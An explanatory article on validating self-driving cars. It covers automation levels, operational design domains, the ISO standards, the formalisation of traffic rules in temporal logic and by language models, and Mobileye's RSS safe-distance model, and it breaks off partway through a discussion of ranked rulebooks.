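# Checking that a self-driving car does what it is supposed to do, and whether that can be specified

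## What it means for a self-driving car to work correctly

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can make all or part of a journey without a person steering, braking or watching the road. Engineers call the hardware and software that do the driving an automated driving system, or ADS. Before a company puts such a car on a public street, somebody has to show that it does what it should, which engineers call validation. The requirements for a brake pump fit on a page that states how much pressure it must produce and within how many milliseconds. Nobody has written an equivalent specification for driving, and people disagree about whether anybody could.

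### How the car drives

Most systems divide driving into four stages and repeat them many times a second. Sensing uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to estimate where the car is and what surrounds it. Prediction estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. Planning computes a path and a speed, which includes deciding things like whether to wait behind a parked van or go round it. Control turns the path and speed into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some newer systems instead use an end-to-end model, a single learned network that turns sensor data into a driving path with few or no hand-written steps in between.

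An error early in this chain can pass uncorrected through the later stages. If the sensing software labels a cyclist as a signpost, the prediction stage will forecast that the object stays still, the planner will leave the gap that suits a signpost, and the controller will follow that path to the centimetre. The cyclist is in danger even though prediction, planning and control each worked correctly on the input they received.

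SAE International, an American engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does what. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), reproduces the scheme in its standard ISO 21448:

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Steps in when the system cannot go on | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
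| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who is ready to drive | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3, since only systems at Level 3 or above count as an ADS. A Level 2 car may steer itself across a whole city, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver, because the design relies on that person watching. The levels do not measure skill, so a Level 4 shuttle that drives slowly round a car park ranks above a Level 2 system that can handle motorways and downtown traffic.

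"Limited" in the last column refers to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the developer designed the system to drive, which can include the place, time of day or weather. ISO also counts the state of the car, including its speed, computing capacity and sensing ability, so a stationary car can leave its ODD if mud covers its lidar.

When a trip cannot continue, the system should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop, and preferably one out of the way of traffic, but getting there is difficult. *A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (Birch, Blackburn and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams in clear weather. If fog comes down, the car is outside its ODD with the feature still in control. The feature cannot just switch off, because the driver may not be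 ready. It has to detect the change in time, then hand over to an alert driver or reach a minimal risk condition. Birch and colleagues also require that the feature not keep handing back control because of common, predictable changes such as the weather, since a system that did so would work poorly even if it respected its ODD.

The driverless taxi services now in operation are Level 4. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest in the United States. It operates in 15 American cities and plans to open in London and Tokyo, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, October 2026) puts its paid rides at more than half a million a week and its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars, a figure from unnamed sources of the news site Semafor. Tesla's service, which began autonomous rides in 2025,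 is far smaller. California's regulator publishes firmer numbers. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses them to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026 and 33.3 million miles over the third quarter, nearly half of them without a passenger.

Apollo Go, a subsidiary of the internet company Baidu, is China's largest robotaxi operator (*Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, 2026). It competes with WeRide, Pony.ai and Momenta. By October, Apollo Go was operating or testing in 30 cities, and it covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an article on Baidu's quarterly results. That is about 21 million miles, fewer than Waymo drove in California alone.

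"Driverless" here means that nobody in the car is driving. Hubbard also found that Waymo's remote staff helped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times for every hundred rides. ISO 21448 covers such help wherever it can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard, so the system that has to work correctly includes that help as well as the car.

### Verification and validation

A specification is a statement, made before testing, of what the system must and must not do. It has to be precise enough for a tester to judge the system's behaviour against it. Verification checks that the system meets its specification. Validation checks that the system does what is needed in the world, including whether the specification was right.

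Suppose a developer's specification requires a car that loses its forward camera to switch on its hazard lights and brake to a stop in its lane within six seconds. Testers disable the camera two hundred times on a track, and the car does this every time, so it passes verification. Some months later, a camera fails as a car is driving over a railway level crossing, and the car stops on the rails as specified. It has met the specification but fails validation, because stopping was meant to reduce risk. More runs on the same track would not have exposed the problem. The developer can add an exception for level crossings, but then has to consider tunnels, blind bends and fire station exits.

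Reliability is a different property again. The car on the crossing was perfectly reliable.

ISO 21448 uses "validation" more narrowly, to mean gaining enough confidence, through examination and tests, that the system will meet its acceptance criteria. A criterion can be as simple as an accident rate per kilometre, which engineers derive from traffic statistics. Checking that rate doesn't require a list of correct manoeuvres.

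In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out that an operational design domain (ODD) describes where a system may drive but not what it must do there, though people sometimes take it for the specification. The three engineers, from the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, propose specifying what the system must do through behavioural competencies, a term they take from an earlier industry document. In their terms, braking is a manoeuvre, while changing lanes to avoid an obstacle is a behaviour because it has a goal. A competency adds conditions and limits that a tester can pass or fail, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second target gap and limited acceleration. They describe 21 competencies for highways, cities and freight yards. Requirements drawn from traffic law are fairly testable. Courtesy, predictability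 and a defensive attitude towards other road users are harder to state formally, they write, though a truck that lacks them creates hazards without breaking any law.

### The V model and where it strains

Car makers have long organised development and testing in the shape of a V. Down the left side, engineers write increasingly detailed documents describing what the vehicle must do, what each system must do to make that possible, and how each component works, and at the bottom they write the code. Up the right side, they test the components, then the systems, then the whole vehicle. Each test checks the requirement written at the same level on the left, so engineers can see when a requirement has no test or a test has no requirement.

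In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner found that this model fits self-driving vehicles badly. The first problem is the document at the top left of the V, which must set out what the car should do in every situation, including rare ones. Machine learning adds to the problem because engineers train a network on examples instead of writing down what it should do. The training data then take the place of the requirement, so testers have nothing written to check the network against. Some planning software also relies on random sampling, so the same test can end differently on two runs, and a single pass is weak evidence.

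The other difficulties arise because there is no human driver. Conventional safety analysis gives a fault a lower risk rating if an ordinary driver could easily steer out of it, but that reduction doesn't apply to an ADS. A conventional system that detects its own failure can shut down and leave the driver in control, whereas an ADS has to keep driving at least until it has stopped somewhere safe.

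Koopman and Wagner recommended that engineers keep using the V but start in narrow conditions, where the list of requirements is shorter, and widen them in phases. They also recommended pairing the complicated planner with a monitor that can overrule it and is simple enough to specify and verify in the traditional way. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to write down which plans the monitor should reject.

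### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

Two standards divide the hazards between them. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, in which some part of the electronics or software fails to work as its designers meant it to. It takes for granted that the intended function is itself safe. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, hazards that arise although nothing is broken. (Deliberate attacks on the software fall under a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434.)

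A car might follow the vehicle ahead too closely and run into it for several reasons. If the requirement was a two-second gap and a programming error produced one second, the car malfunctioned. If the requirement itself was one second, the code was correct but the specification was insufficient. If the requirement was two seconds and was correctly programmed, but heavy rain shortened the range of a working radar, ISO would call it a performance insufficiency, a limit of what the equipment can do. A malfunction calls for restoring the design, while either kind of insufficiency calls for changing the design or narrowing the ODD.

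The distinction between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults is partly a convention. ISO concedes that the first could be counted among the second, but separates them because they require different measures. Functional insufficiencies also tend to stay hidden. They do no harm until what ISO calls a triggering condition activates them, and a car can drive for a long time without meeting one. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake hard on an open highway.

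The scope of ISO 21448 begins with insufficient specification. Its examples are an incomplete rule for following distance and an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because nobody included it. ISO adds that such a gap can be known or unknown at any given point in the system's life. The industry's own standard therefore treats the specification that verification relies on as a possible cause of crashes, so conforming to that specification cannot be what makes a car's behaviour correct.

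In ISO's usage, "intended" behaviour is what the developer intended, so the word does not help much in defining what it means for the car to work correctly. ISO notes that this behaviour may not match what the driver expects. A manoeuvre the developer intended can therefore still surprise everyone else on the road.

Birch and colleagues observe that the standards in this field set goals without stating how much remaining risk is reasonable, so a developer cannot argue that a system is safe just because it complies with a standard. Engineers have to make the argument for safety themselves, in a structured document called a safety case.

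### The sceptical argument

These difficulties suggest an argument that validating a self-driving car is impossible to finish:

1. Validation compares a system's behaviour with a specification.
2. No complete specification of good driving exists.
3. Therefore the validation of a self-driving car cannot be complete.

Premise 1 is true of verification by definition. For validation it needs defending, because the car on the level crossing failed although its behaviour matched the specification. People judged it by the purpose of the stop instead. A sceptic can answer that this purpose was an unwritten specification, or that an acceptance criterion such as an accident rate is a short written specification. The premise holds only if one of these answers is right. The rival view is that people can recognise bad driving when they see it, as a driving examiner does, without first having a statement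 that rules it out.

Premise 2 depends on what "complete" means. "Drive without unreasonable risk" covers every situation on every road, but it gives a tester nothing to measure, and ISO defines unreasonable risk by reference to society's moral concepts. The premise therefore has to be about specifications that cover every case and are exact enough to test. It also has to hold within a given ODD, and a fenced loop at walking pace is much easier to specify than a city at night. The evidence so far supports a modest version of the premise. Shinde and colleagues say that their 21 competencies are not a complete list, and ISO allows for unknown gaps at every stage. But to justify the "cannot" in the conclusion, the sceptic has to show that no such specification could ever be written, perhaps because traffic keeps producing situations that no finite list covers.

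The argument also works only if "specification" means the same thing in both premises. If any standard of judgement counts, premise 1 is easy to grant, but premise 2 looks doubtful because a broad standard can cover everything. Counting only exact, testable statements makes premise 2 look strong and premise 1 doubtful. A sceptic could answer this objection by showing that nobody can apply a broad standard to a particular piece of driving without relying on an exact one.

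Even then, the conclusion might matter less than it appears to, because ISO 21448 requires the absence of unreasonable risk, which is weaker than completeness. The standard also has a separate clause for evaluating the risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet identified. The sceptical argument does not address whether anyone can estimate that risk well enough to call it reasonable.

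## Writing traffic law and safe distance as exact rules

The most direct way to state what a self-driving car should do is to write the rules down exactly. Every country already has a traffic code, and courts have interpreted it for decades. Traffic law is also shorter, more stable and more concrete than, say, tax law, because strangers who meet at a junction have only a second or two to work out who goes first. It might therefore seem that engineers only have to translate the code into a form that a computer can check.

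### Why traffic law is not yet a specification

Traffic codes contain terms that sensors cannot measure. Dutch drivers must keep right "as much as possible" and stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to do so reasonably. Rizaldi and Immler (2020), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, point out that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national codes, defines safe distance only informally and does not specify how large it must be.

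The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of law open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A general word has clear cases and doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly bans a lorry, but somebody has to decide whether it also bans a child's electric toy car. Hart did not think better drafting would remove the doubt, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they would want in the cases they did not foresee.

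Open texture is different from vagueness, though the two are easy to confuse. "A short distance" is vague because it has no definite boundary on a known scale, and engineers can fix that by picking a number. A term has open texture when cases that nobody has thought of could make its meaning unclear. "Driver" seemed precise for a century, until cars could drive themselves. Engineers can't resolve such cases in advance by picking a number.

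Traffic codes also have exceptions that nobody has listed. One article of the Dutch road traffic act forbids any behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic. It covers dangerous driving that the detailed rules miss, and it overrides those rules whenever obeying them would cause danger. The written rules resolve some conflicts themselves. For example, a driver must not block a junction but must stop there if a police officer signals to, because an officer's instructions take priority. Courts have had to resolve others, as when the Dutch supreme court ruled in 2002 that drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, must give way to everyone, whatever the ordinary priority rules require.

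Logicians can handle known exceptions by ranking the rules or by writing the exceptions into them, as in "keep right, unless in a motorway traffic jam". Neither method helps a computer detect that a new situation needs an exception nobody has written.

Traffic law also relies on knowledge that its drafters assumed readers would have. Dutch drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty, and must not cut through a motorised funeral procession. A person recognises both at a glance, but a car has to infer them from camera and lidar data. One Dutch court remarked that cyclists without lights are not unusual in a city like Amsterdam, which a careful driver there has to know even though it isn't in the traffic code.

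A developer can try to avoid defining a vague term like "safe distance" by making the car very cautious. If the car always keeps twice the distance any court would ask, nobody needs to know exactly where a safe distance begins. This works for a rule with a limit on one side only, but traffic law also protects the flow of traffic, which limits how cautious a car can be. In 2015, police in California stopped one of Google's experimental cars, which was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped its speed at 25 mph for safety, but California law forbids driving so slowly that it impedes normal traffic. A car that keeps well clear of one vague limit may cross another, so somebody has to put numbers on both.

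### One rule as a formula

*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) translates traffic law into exact rules in two steps. Codification turns a legal sentence into a logical structure but leaves terms like "safe distance" as undefined labels. Concretisation, which the researchers found harder, then defines each label in terms of positions, speeds and accelerations.

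They codified the German overtaking rules in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added operators for time. The rules require a driver who has passed another car to move back to the right lane as soon as possible. They wrote this as:

**G ( merging ↔ safe-to-return )**

G means "at every moment", and ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. "Merging" is true when the car starts to move back, and "safe-to-return" is true when there is enough room ahead of the car it has overtaken.

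Rizaldi and colleagues tested the formulas on a simulated run from an existing motion planner, in which a car starting at 16.7 m/s overtook one travelling at 11.1 m/s. The run satisfied the other overtaking rules but broke this one, because there was already room to return before the car began to merge. When they weakened ↔ to →, so that the car may merge only if it is safe to return, the same run passed. But a car that stays in the left lane forever also satisfies the weaker formula. "As soon as possible" presumably means something in between, such as returning within a few seconds. Rizaldi and colleagues suggest using a logic with explicit durations to express this, though the German text does not specify how many seconds.

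Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used a logic of that kind in 2020. They drew on German law, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They first reworded each motorway rule in precise everyday language, so that lawyers could check it, and only then wrote the formula. With shortened names, their rule for following another vehicle is:

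**G ( same-lane ∧ in-front ∧ ¬ O≤3s ( cut-in ∧ P ¬ cut-in ) ⇒ safe-distance )**

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| G | At every moment of the recording |
| same-lane | The tested car and the other vehicle share at least one lane |
| in-front | The other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the tested car's front bumper |
| ∧ and ¬ | "And" and "not" |
| O≤3s | At some moment in the last three seconds |
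| cut-in | The other vehicle straddles two lanes and is heading into the tested car's lane |
| P | At the moment just before |
| ⇒ | If everything on the left is true, the right must be true |
| safe-distance | The gap is larger than a distance computed from both speeds, both cars' braking and a reaction time |

The inner bracket is true at the start of a cut-in, when the other vehicle is cutting in now but was not a moment before. The whole formula requires the car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began cutting in during the last three seconds. This makes one of the tacit exceptions explicit, since few people would blame a driver for being too close to a vehicle that has just cut in.

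The researchers chose the three-second value. They also chose to define congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the lane travelling at no more than 10 km/h, and to read "slightly higher speed" as a difference of less than 20 km/h. These choices make the formulas exact, but another team could choose differently without misreading the law.

Maierhofer and colleagues then checked more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from drone recordings of German motorways. Only 62.92% kept the safe distance, 77.92% kept to the speed limits, and 36.56% obeyed every rule evaluated. The distance formula assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer. With a realistic human reaction time, even more drivers would have failed. The recordings can't show whether most drivers on these roads break the law within a few seconds of observation or the formulas are stricter than the law as police and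 courts apply it. In either case, a car that obeyed all the formulas would drive differently from most of the traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that strict compliance need not disrupt traffic, because automated cars react faster than people do.

All the vehicles passed certain rules, such as the bans on reversing and U-turns, but only because none of the recorded drivers tried either. This suggests that the formulas for these rules do not raise false alarms, but does not show that they would detect a violation.

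These formulas cover motorways, which have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules in the literature.

### Test assertions from the Highway Code

Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, turned parts of the UK Highway Code, which also covers city streets, into assertions, which are pass-or-fail checks that a computer runs on driving data. Some assertions must hold all the time, some must hold only at a particular instant, and others depend on what happens before or after an instant. For example, a check at the moment a car enters an exit lane might require its indicator to have been on for the previous five seconds.

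Rule 163 tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. Harper and colleagues made this exact by checking whether, as the car crosses the centre line, the gap is larger than the car's thinking distance plus its braking distance. The Code gives no distance for this situation, so they chose the threshold themselves.

To make the first clause of Rule 162 exact, that the road should be "sufficiently clear ahead", the researchers had to model the geometry of the whole manoeuvre. The distance a car needs depends on the speeds of all three vehicles and on how sharply the overtaking car pulls out and cuts back in. The researchers computed the required distance for each of three driving styles and compared it with the distance available in three simulated runs. In each run, the test car passed a parked vehicle at 25 mph while another car approached at the same speed.

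| Distance to oncoming car at the start | What happened | Relaxed style | Nominal style | Aggressive style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 76.43 m | Safe pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 58.33 m | Near miss | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 35.63 m | Collision | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The test car drove in roughly the nominal style each time, so the nominal column matches what happened. But a tester outside the car usually cannot know which style the car has planned, and at 58 metres the result of the check depends on that plan. Harper and colleagues note that a tester can assume the most cautious style, but this fails manoeuvres that would have been safe.

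Some clauses cannot be tested. Under Rule 163, drivers should also not assume that they can simply follow another vehicle that is overtaking. Harper and colleagues left out such clauses, which concern what a driver thinks, because no standard exists for a car to report its reasoning.

Four checks were also applied to a video of a human driver's failed overtake. The road looked clear at the start, so every check passed. About six seconds later, an oncoming car emerged from behind a dip and a bend, and three of the four checks failed at once. The verdict then returned to "pass" for a few frames because light rain had blurred the picture and the oncoming car was still small in it. An exact rule can still give the wrong verdict when its measurements are poor.

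The Highway Code has several hundred rules, and Harper and colleagues estimate that a single rule could easily need five to ten assertions. The only practical way they know to check that an assertion matches its rule is for people to read both and compare them. A computer can verify that a car satisfies a formula, but checking that the formula captures the law is validation, which must be repeated for every clause.

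China has gone furthest towards using such criteria officially. UNECE's *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) records a presentation by China's representative to a United Nations working party. A research institute under the Ministry of Public Security had found that automated test vehicles followed traffic rules inconsistently. The institute's method is based on the principle that an automated driving system should obey the same rules as human drivers in the country where it operates. The method divides driving into 12 core tasks, grouped under safety, operation and interaction, and sets 398 evaluation criteria. Testers apply these in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads, and China was already using the findings to evaluate vehicles in its pilot of Level 3 systems.

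A list of 398 criteria gives developers and inspectors specific requirements to argue about, which the instruction "drive safely" does not. But the length of the list doesn't show that it is complete, because a criterion can only test for an exception that its drafters thought of.

### Translation by language model

Writing hundreds of formulas by hand is slow, and the work has to be redone for each country. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses that legal duties vary with the traffic scenario and the jurisdiction, and proposes a pipeline that uses a language model to derive the driving requirements for a given scenario.

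Published accuracy figures for this kind of translation are moderate. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports 72.91% accuracy for TR2MTL, a 2024 system that used GPT-4 to translate German and Vienna Convention traffic rules into temporal logic.

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. German courts had inferred all twenty from a single road marking, the solid white line. The prompt told the model to work in four stages: identify who must do what and under which conditions, describe the traffic scene in words, map the scene to logical terms, and write the code with an explanation.

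One of their examples forbids drivers from using the oncoming lane to overtake where there is a solid white line. To formalise this rule, the model had to add facts missing from it, such as that the road has at least two lanes and that the line separates opposing traffic. Drafters of traffic law take such facts for granted as common sense.

The staged prompt produced correct code for 15 of the 20 rules (75%). Giving the model nineteen worked examples and the original wording of the rules produced 60%, and using simplified, more logical English, again with nineteen examples, produced 55%. The ranking is uncertain because 60% and 75% differ by only three rules. The model, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared, so these scores are weak evidence of what is possible now.

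Even so, a better model would mainly help with codification. It might infer that a road with a centre line has two lanes, which is a matter of fact. But when the law requires a "safe" gap without specifying its size, the text contains no correct number for a model to find. A model can suggest one, perhaps from court decisions, but somebody with authority still has to adopt it.

### A safe distance derived from physics

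In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, instead approached the safe gap from physics and a general legal idea, the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way when others fail to give it, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

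The first rule applies to two cars in one lane. The rear car is at a safe distance if it can stop without hitting the front car, even in the worst case. In that case, the front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, and the rear car keeps accelerating for a moment before it responds. The rear car then brakes only as hard as it has committed to braking.

Let v₁ and v₂ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ the rear car's reaction time. Let a be the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b₁ its minimum braking afterwards, and b₂ the assumed maximum braking of the front car.

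- The front car travels v₂² / 2b₂ before it stops.
- During the reaction time, the rear car travels v₁ρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v₁ + aρ.
- The rear car then needs a further (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ to stop.

The safe distance is what the rear car travels minus what the front car travels:

**d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂**

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing only the final stopping points is enough to rule out a collision on the way, because the front car is assumed to brake harder than the rear one. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is the slower one from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

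Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s². The result then depends on how hard the rear car is sure to brake:

| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance during the reaction time | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 55.1 m | 36.8 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
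| Safe distance | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |

Changing one assumption almost halves the gap. Maierhofer and colleagues used a similar formula for German motorways. It gives only about 7 metres at the same speeds, because they assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and nearly equal, very hard braking by both cars. All three answers are exact, but at most one can be the right gap to require on a given road.

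RSS has a different rule for head-on traffic because both cars have to brake. The safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, and the car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. If both approach at 20 m/s with the same reaction time and acceleration, and the car in its proper lane brakes at 4 m/s² while the other brakes at 6 m/s², the safe distance is about 112 metres.

### What RSS proves

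A safe distance is only useful with a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too small. RSS calls such a situation dangerous and defines a proper response to it. During the reaction time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least b₁ until it has stopped or the situation is no longer dangerous. If it is stationary and the situation is still dangerous, it must not start moving.

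Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds like this will never hit the car in front. The car starts in a situation that is not dangerous. A dangerous situation must come before any collision, and from the moment one begins, the proper response leaves enough room to stop. Once the danger has passed, the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for following distance with a theorem prover, a computer program that checks each step of a proof.

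The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b₂ and never reverses, that the rear car responds within ρ and can brake at b₁, and that the rear car measures the gap and the speeds correctly. If these assumptions hold, a car following the rules will not cause a crash, and if everyone followed them, there would be no crashes at all. The car could still be hit by someone who breaks the rules. For example, if it is surrounded by other vehicles on a motorway, it can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that rules of this kind could at least make it easier to decide who was to blame.

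RSS does not require a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, though a considerate human driver might do so if the road ahead is clear. This is partly because such a rule would make the proof much harder. RSS considers the other vehicles one at a time, works out the most acceleration that each allows, and obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that this method would fail if RSS also told the car to speed up, because the car ahead might be braking at the same moment.

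Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is less about how to drive than about breaking safety down into conditions a computer can check. A car that never leaves its parking space meets the following-distance rule, so RSS can be only part of a specification of good driving. A developer still has to specify where the car should go and how readily it should pull out into traffic.

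### Objections to RSS and the choice of parameters

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast examined the assumptions behind the following-distance formula. They questioned whether a real car can know the values it has to put into the formula, but did not dispute the mathematics. Weast worked at Intel, which by then owned Mobileye, so one of the critics was an insider.

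Road grip is the clearest case. Tyres, brakes, slope and surface all affect how hard a car can brake, and the surface can differ between the two cars. Suppose the rear car in the example assumes it can brake at 6 m/s² and keeps 22 metres, but the road under it allows only 4 m/s² while the front car still brakes at 8. The rear car will hit the stationary front car at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h, even though it applied the formula correctly, because its braking figure was wrong. If rain halves the braking of both cars, from 6 and 8 m/s² to 3 and 4, the safe distance still rises from 22 to about 34 metres.

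Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already allowed for different parameters on wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues suggested dividing the ODD into many small parts, each with its own values. Either approach is better than using the worst case everywhere, which would leave very large gaps between cars on a dry road. But both require the car to know what surface it is on before it brakes, which it may only be able to learn by braking.

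Sensing errors have a similar effect. If the front car is doing 18 m/s and the sensors report 20, the computed safe distance is almost 5 metres too short. Mobileye chose to validate sensing separately from planning, and to use at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of one fatality per billion hours. Their argument depends on the subsystems failing independently, but heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time.

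Choosing the parameters is harder still, because better sensors would not settle it. With a higher b₂, fewer front cars will ever brake harder than the model assumes, but the required distance grows. At the extreme, the rear car must assume that any vehicle ahead could stop instantly, and the 22 metres in the example become 47. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this would not allow a normal flow of traffic, so they want regulators to set reasonable values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

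The engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in 2022. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider in common situations, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. It does not set the values, so two developers can both follow it while their cars keep quite different distances. But because every model must include a figure for how hard the car ahead might brake, a regulator can still ask what that figure is and where it came from.

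Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that the RSS rules have no legal basis. The duty of care is law, but Mobileye's interpretation of it does not become law by being precise. A court could find that a car kept its RSS distance and still drove carelessly, for instance because its developer had assumed better brakes than the car had.

The theorem still holds despite these objections, but they show that it depends on measurements of braking, grip and sensor error on real roads, and on a decision about how much bad behaviour by other road users the car should allow for.

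### Rolling through a stop sign

The laws discussed so far are too loose to program, but the American rule for stop signs is easy to formalise. It requires a complete stop, so the car's speed must be zero at some moment before it enters the junction. The difficulty is that this rule is stricter than the way many people drive, which is to slow to walking pace, look around and carry on.

Tesla programmed some of its cars to do the same. Its "Full Self-Driving" beta software, a Level 2 system, let them roll through junctions where every approach had a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph. A car would do this only if it detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. After meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, Tesla recalled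 53,822 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature through a software update. Tesla told the regulator that it knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature.

The conditions for a rolling stop amounted to a specification, more exact than most human drivers could give for their own rolling stops. Nothing had malfunctioned, and a car that met every condition would have passed verification. The regulator objected to the specification itself, because a car that does not stop at a stop sign may increase the risk of a crash.

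There is a case for the feature. MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), a post on a law journal's blog, argues that people find automated cars too passive and timid, and that makers may have to program them to break traffic law for them to behave safely and predictably among human drivers. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll through might rear-end it when it stops. The post also warns that manufacturers could become liable for the results.

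The case against it is stronger for stop signs. Tesla's conditions for rolling through depended on what the car detected, and the car may have missed a pedestrian. A full stop gives the car, and anyone it has missed, more time. Requiring one therefore adds a safety margin against errors of perception, which a list of detected objects cannot rule out. Tesla had also made the decision to roll through in advance for tens of thousands of cars, whereas a person who does so makes a single decision that a police officer can penalise.

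Common practice is therefore a poor substitute for the law as a specification, but a car may still need to break an exact rule in some situations. Suppose a van has broken down in a narrow street with a solid white line, and there is no oncoming traffic. Most drivers would cross the line to go round the van, and few people would object. A car that treats the line as absolute will wait until somebody tows the van away, and will itself block the street. Engineers who want the car to go round have to state which rule takes priority over which, and under what conditions. One proposal, called rulebooks, does this by ranking the rules by importance.

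## Choosing between aims that conflict

Suppose a cyclist has stopped beside the broken-down van to talk to its driver, and a self-driving car comes up behind them. It cannot pass without crossing the solid white line, and another car is approaching in the distance in the opposite lane. The self-driving car should stay on its side of the line, leave the cyclist enough room and avoid blocking the street. No path meets all three requirements, so every path violates a specification that merely lists them.

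### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed settling such conflicts with a rulebook, which is a set of ranked rules. They used this format on the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. Each rule gives every possible path a score, where zero means full compliance and higher scores mean worse violations.

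The scores matter most when the car has to break a rule. If the score for a speed limit is 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly does not improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the largest amount by which the car exceeds it. For a collision with a person, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision still brakes.

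The car behind the van has three candidate paths. A rule against collisions ranks above everything else, but all three paths score zero on it because the oncoming car is far enough away. The scores on the other rules, with invented numbers, are:

| Path | Metres short of a 1.5 m gap to the cyclist | Metres over the solid line | Seconds of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 0 | 60 or more |
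| Close pass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Wide pass | 0 | 1.0 | 6 |

When every rule has its own rank, the comparison starts with the most important one. If two paths score differently on it, the lower score wins and the remaining rules don't matter. If they tie, the next rule decides. The best path then depends on the ranking:

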